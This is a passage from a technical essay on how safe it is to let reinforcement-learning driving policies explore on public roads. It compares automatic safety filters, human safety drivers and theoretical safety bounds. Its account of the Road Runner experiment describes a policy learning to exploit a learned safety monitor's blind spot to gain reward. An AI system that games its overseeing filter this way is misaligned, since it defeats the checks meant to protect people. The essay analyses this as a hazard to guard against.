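| 40 m | 11 m | −3.2 m/s²: the car must brake |
| 29 m | 0 | −6.9 m/s²: full braking |

A policy that drives at a steady 45 mph keeps control until the car is 49 metres from the van. The filter then brakes, gently at first and harder as the margin shrinks. Once h is below zero, the rule requires harder braking than the car can produce, so the fallback no longer works.

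The filter still depends on its inputs. In Tempe, until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, Uber's software predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. A barrier function that relied on those predictions would not have braked for her before then.

### Does a person meet the conditions?

The formula for the human override makes the switch depend on the policy's proposed action, but in a real car the safety driver sees only the movement that follows, after the action has reached the wheels. At 45 mph, turning the front wheels by about one degree is enough to push the car out of its lane, and the driver can't see such a small turn through the windscreen.

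People are much better at predicting danger than a barrier function or a policy early in training. Goecks and colleagues argue that a person can foresee dangerous situations that the policy cannot, because the policy has so little experience at that stage. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow. A barrier function accounts for the child only if an engineer has written a rule for that situation.

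But the driver's prediction has to allow for the driver's own delay. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the margin in front of the van becomes

$$h=s-1.5v-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 45 mph this reaches zero 60 metres from the van rather than 29. A driver has to act 11 metres before the automatic filter in the example would have intervened.

Steering faults leave even less time. If the front wheels turn by an angle δ, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles accelerates sideways at about v² tan δ / 2.8. A driver who begins to steer back after t seconds, as hard as the fault steered away, leaves the car a total of v²t² tan δ / 2.8 metres to one side. To keep this within the 0.9 metres available in an ordinary lane,

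$$vt\le\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times2.8}{\tan\delta}}$$

With the wheels at an assumed full lock of 30 degrees, the car can travel 2.1 metres before the driver must start to correct it. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car can go no faster than 5 km/h, which is walking pace. At Wayve's limit of 10 km/h, the driver would have 0.75 seconds, though reacting late did little harm on an empty road.

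The last condition is that the filter must do this for every action. A policy running at ten steps a second proposes 36,000 actions an hour. A computed rule checks them all the same way, but a person's attention fades over a long shift.

### What happened when people could block every action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) gave a human supervisor several advantages that a safety driver doesn't have on the road. At each step of three Atari games, the supervisor saw the state of the game and the policy's proposed action, and could block that action before the game carried it out. The researchers slowed the games down so that the supervisor could keep up, and chose only disasters that a player can avoid at the last moment, which they call locally avoidable.

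When the person blocked an action, the game received a safe one instead, and the policy received a penalty. The program recorded each of the person's decisions, and after about four and a half hours the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to copy them. The Blocker then supervised the policy for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at normal speed. The researchers set it to block some harmless actions rather than risk allowing harmful ones.

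| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The player's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the policy caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so this is a large improvement even in Road Runner. But one death in 10,000 frames would still be a high rate in on-road driving.

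Road Runner was harder partly because the policy could score more by losing a life at the right moment and repeating the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the policy learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to catch it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of a policy with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

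This failure is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to let a policy explore on a road. When exploiting the filter's mistakes increases the reward, exploration is in effect a search for those mistakes. For example, a driving policy rewarded for progress could learn to pass cyclists at the closest distance its safety driver tolerates.

#### Why the supervisor can't leave

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the policy a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking the actions that caused it. Catastrophes became rarer but never stopped.

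In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. A policy that avoids a disaster sees fewer examples of it, and the network loses what it had learned as training continues. Even after the policy had mastered the game, the probability it gave a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. While it was still learning, it attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when learning was switched off and the policy always took its most likely action.

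A policy that is still learning could pass parked vans correctly for an hour, then return to an old mistake after the next update, just when the safety driver has stopped expecting it.

#### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person has to watch before a Blocker has enough examples:

$$C=t\times q\times N$$

t is the time the person needs per observation, q is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, q was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours of the person's time.

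The low q came from a policy that repeatedly chose unsafe actions. After the policy learned to avoid them, q rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with that later policy, the same formula would have given 110 days of continuous watching, or about 11 months of eight-hour days, to teach the Blocker one simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges spread over many rooms, they estimated at least a year of human supervision.

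As the policy improves, a supervisor needs more time to collect each example of a dangerous proposal. Suppose a car proposes something dangerous once every 1,000 miles and averages 25 mph. A supervisor would wait 40 hours for each example. Collecting 120 would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work. In Pong, 120 examples were enough only because the forbidden zone was a strip at the bottom of the screen.

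Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to more complex environments. They suggested calling on the human supervisor only when the policy enters unfamiliar situations, but noted that the program deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. They also ruled out using the scheme for real-world tasks that are inherently fast. Driving is only partly such a task, because a test team can slow the car but not the traffic around it.

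### The safety bounds for HACO and HAIM-DRL

Two of the methods that learn from takeovers come with a theorem about safety during training. Li, Peng and Zhou proved it for HACO, and Huang and colleagues give the same bound for HAIM-DRL:

$$V\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

V is the expected number of unsafe steps while the person and the policy share control, with later steps discounted by γ. The error rate ε is a limit on the probability that the person's own action is unsafe, and the error rate κ is a limit on how often the person lets an unsafe action through. K′ is the person's tolerance, the size of the range of actions the person would not override.

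If γ = 0.99, K′ = 4 and the error rates are assumed to be ε = 0.0001 and κ = 0.001, the bound is 0.11. K′ cannot exceed 4 when steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1. A discount factor of 0.99 covers roughly the next 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second, so the bound allows about one unsafe step every 90 seconds. Limiting unsafe steps to one per 10,000 hours of driving would require ε + κ to be below about three in a billion.

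Nobody has measured such error rates in a person. The theorem's conclusion about the trial depends on assumptions about the supervisor, so it is no use to a test manager who cannot support those assumptions.

#### Problems with the proof

In both printed proofs, the ε in the tolerance term becomes ε² between the second-to-last line and the last, which appears to be a mistake. With ε, the bound in the example would be about 4.1 instead of 0.11, and nearly all of it would come from the person's tolerance.

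The conclusion still holds, by a shorter argument. Every action the car takes comes either from the person, in which case it is unsafe with probability at most ε, or from the policy with the person's permission, in which case κ bounds the risk. The risk at each step is therefore at most ε + κ, and the discounted total is at most (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), without the tolerance term.

This works only if κ is the probability that the policy proposes something unsafe and the person lets it through. In both papers, however, the formula for κ gives the area of the unsafe actions that the person would allow, regardless of how likely the policy is to choose them. Suppose those actions form a patch with an area of 0.001, about 0.03 wide in both steering and acceleration. If the policy has settled on an action inside the patch, every step is unsafe, rather than one in a thousand. The Road Runner policy settled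 on a blind spot of this kind.

#### Problems with the assumptions

Both error rates must hold in every state the car can reach. If the car is travelling at 45 mph and is five metres from a van, no action by the policy or the driver is safe, so ε there is 1. The assumption can hold only if the car never gets into such a state. A barrier function is meant to keep the car out of these states, but here that is only assumed.

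Like the formula for the human override, the theorem has no reaction time in it, although Li, Peng and Zhou designed HACO's penalty with late takeovers in mind. Nor does κ change during the trial, as if the supervisor were as alert in the third hour as in the first. (They gave their own participants at least three hours' rest after each session of about an hour.)

Huang and colleagues argue that supervisors, like driving instructors, can have different styles as long as they meet the assumptions. That is reasonable, but it makes checking the assumptions more important. Their check requires that the expert fail no more than once.

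The simulator results give a rough idea of the real error rates. With a human guardian at the wheel, training with HACO and training with HAIM-DRL each produced about 30 collisions in 30,000 steps, or one every 100 seconds. If collisions count as unsafe, ε + κ must have been at least 0.001 on average, over 300,000 times the value needed to limit unsafe steps to one in 10,000 hours.

Li, Peng and Zhou describe HACO's training as two orders of magnitude safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. That is true of total collisions, since soft actor-critic, their best unsupervised competitor, had about 2,770. But soft actor-critic trained for a million steps, so its rate was 2.8 collisions per thousand steps, compared with HACO's 1.0. (This comparison favors soft actor-critic, because most of its steps came after it had learned to drive fairly well.) A large part of HACO's advantage is that it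 finished training sooner, so the car had fewer chances to crash. On a road, learning quickly may protect people as much as the supervisor does.

### Why risk need not fall as the software improves

The supervisor's miss rate also depends on the software. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outline a safety case for road testing, a structured argument, with evidence, that the tests are acceptably safe. The company has to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and deals with failures adequately, and that the software fails in ways a person can supervise. A company with excellent drivers could fail on this last point if its cars swerve without warning.

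Koopman and Osyk warn that supervision gets harder as the software matures. Suppose a company tests three generations of its software. All the hazard and miss rates here are assumed:

| Software | Miles between hazards | Hazards the driver misses | Miles between unhandled hazards | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Better | 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 | about 1,050 |
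| Best | 2,000 | 25% | 8,000 | about 2,670 |

The three figures are 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 for the early version, 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 for the better one and 2,000 / 0.25 = 8,000 for the best. The best version makes half as many dangerous errors as the better one, but testing it is two and a half times as risky. It is even riskier than testing the early version, although the company's takeover count improves with each version.

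Doubling the distance between hazards lowers the risk only if the driver's miss rate less than doubles. In the example, the miss rate would have had to stay below 10%. The problem eventually goes away, since software with one hazard every 100,000 miles would be safer than any of these versions even if the driver missed every hazard. But the stage in between, when better software can raise the risk, may last for most of a test programme.

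A driver's miss rate can also rise without any loss of attention. Suppose that in 1,000 miles the software produces 99 slow faults, such as drifting within the lane, and one sudden swerve, and that the driver misses 0.1% of the slow faults and half of the swerves. The driver then misses about 0.6 faults per 1,000 miles, a miss rate of 0.6%. If engineers fix all the slow faults, the software produces a hundredth as many faults, but the driver's miss rate rises to 50% and the number of unhandled faults falls by only about a sixth.

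*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same point about learned software. The probability that a safety driver acts successfully depends on which failures the driver faces, and this mix changes as the system learns, so a miss rate measured on last month's policy may not apply to the current one.

For a policy that learns on the road, as in the Tianjin campus trial, the whole sequence can take an afternoon.

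### Is an exploring policy easier or harder to supervise?

Supervision is in some ways easier at the start of training. Wayve's random policy needed a takeover every few seconds, and drivers don't become complacent about a car that fails so often. They expect a fault at any moment and don't have to wonder whether the car is about to correct itself. The car also doesn't need to go fast at this stage, so the test team can keep it slow enough for an ordinary reaction time. Finally, the driver needs no mathematical model of the vehicle and can start supervising any learning algorithm immediately.

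A human supervisor may also restrict the policy less than a crude rule would. A fixed steering limit would prevent some turns, whereas a driver can allow a sharp turn into an empty car park. However, the policy picks up the driver's habits. Li, Peng and Zhou report that their experts usually rescued the car by slowing down, and that the trained policies drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

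Exploration noise is abrupt. In Wayve's simulator, the random part of each command had a typical size of 0.4, where 1 is the maximum command. Assuming full lock is 30 degrees, noise of that size changes the angle of the front wheels by 12 degrees. At 10 km/h this produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s², which a driver can easily handle. At 45 mph the same angle would require about 31 m/s², three times what tyres can deliver, so the car would skid before anyone could react. Using a driver as the safety filter therefore requires limiting the noise beforehand, and that limit is itself a simple automatic filter.

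Each update also makes the driver's expectations out of date. Under SAE International's guidance for road testing, managers should tell test drivers about software updates that affect how the vehicle behaves, and engineers should tune the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged that the change poses no unacceptable risk. The delivery robot that Peng, Liu and Zhou trained in 2025 updated its policy after every action, five times a second. That is too fast for a qualified person to evaluate each change or for a supervisor to learn how each version behaves.

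A reviewer could evaluate a fixed limit on what any version of the policy may do. This is a practical argument for a computed filter, separate from the issue of human reaction time.

### Alternatives to a person alone

| Arrangement | Does the policy explore on the road? | What stops a dangerous action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver alone | Yes | The driver | Sudden faults and fading attention |
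| Automatic filter, with a driver behind it | Yes | The filter, then the driver | Whatever the filter's sensors or model miss |
| Exploration in simulation | No | The driver, during tests of a frozen policy | Differences between simulator and road |
| Learning from logged driving | No | The driver, during tests of a frozen policy | Situations that nobody drove into |

#### Learning from logged driving

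A policy can learn from recordings without exploring, but this takes a lot of data. Li, Peng and Zhou recorded an hour of expert driving in their simulator, about 36,000 steps, and trained two policies on it. Simple copying succeeded in 1% of test runs. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, succeeded in 11% and had nearly seven collisions per run. HACO reached 83% in less than an hour of supervised driving.

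An hour of driving is a small sample compared with the 30 hours used for Wayve's 2019 tests in Cambridge. Testing a frozen version of the policy, then retraining it on the driver's takeovers before the next test, fills some of the gaps in the data. Each round is slower than learning in the car, but the driver knows which version is running.

#### Exploring in simulation

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so a simulator is the obvious place for the random stage of learning. But Li and colleagues in Tianjin mention that simulators differ from reality in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise. Saunders and colleagues think other people are the harder problem, because a simulator would have to predict how they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and safety matters most in situations involving people.

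Another, less obvious drawback of starting in simulation is that the safety driver begins with a car that rarely fails, because simulation has already removed the easy, frequent faults. In the table of three software versions, the company would skip the first row. This is still much better than starting with a random policy in traffic, but from the first day the driver will need the supervision that a mature system calls for.

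#### An automatic filter with a person behind it

An automatic filter can stop a sudden swerve, and a person can notice what the filter's sensors miss. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on highway merging that combined reinforcement learning with a shield based on barrier functions. The shield corrected the policy's actions as the car drove.

The automatic filter has to act early enough for the driver to step in if it fails, though. In the example with the van, the filter first brakes 49 metres away, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds has to act by 60 metres, so one who waits to see whether the filter works will be too late. With k = 0.5 instead of 1, the filter would begin to brake 70 metres away, and a driver who noticed at once that it had not done so would have 2 seconds before the last chance to stop. Noticing at once is optimistic, because the first braking is gentle. The drawback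 of the lower k is that the car would slow early for vans it would have passed without trouble.

The Tianjin group's two trials on real vehicles fit this division of labour. The group relied on a human driver in 2025, when the policy started out random, and on a computed filter in 2026, when the policy had already learned to copy human driving. But the group used the filter on obstacle courses, without the pedestrians, cyclists and cars of the campus roads, so it has not shown that the filter could replace the driver on those roads.

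*UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on physical machines, gives more of the supervisor's job to a learned program, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand control back. The program learns at the same time as the policy. A person remains as an external backstop.

A learned filter could save a lot of tiring work, since most methods that learn from people need someone to watch every moment. But it can have blind spots, as the Blocker did in Road Runner, and here the policy keeps exploring while the filter keeps changing. A human supervisor would have to catch what the filter misses, and would be watching a system that seldom needs help.
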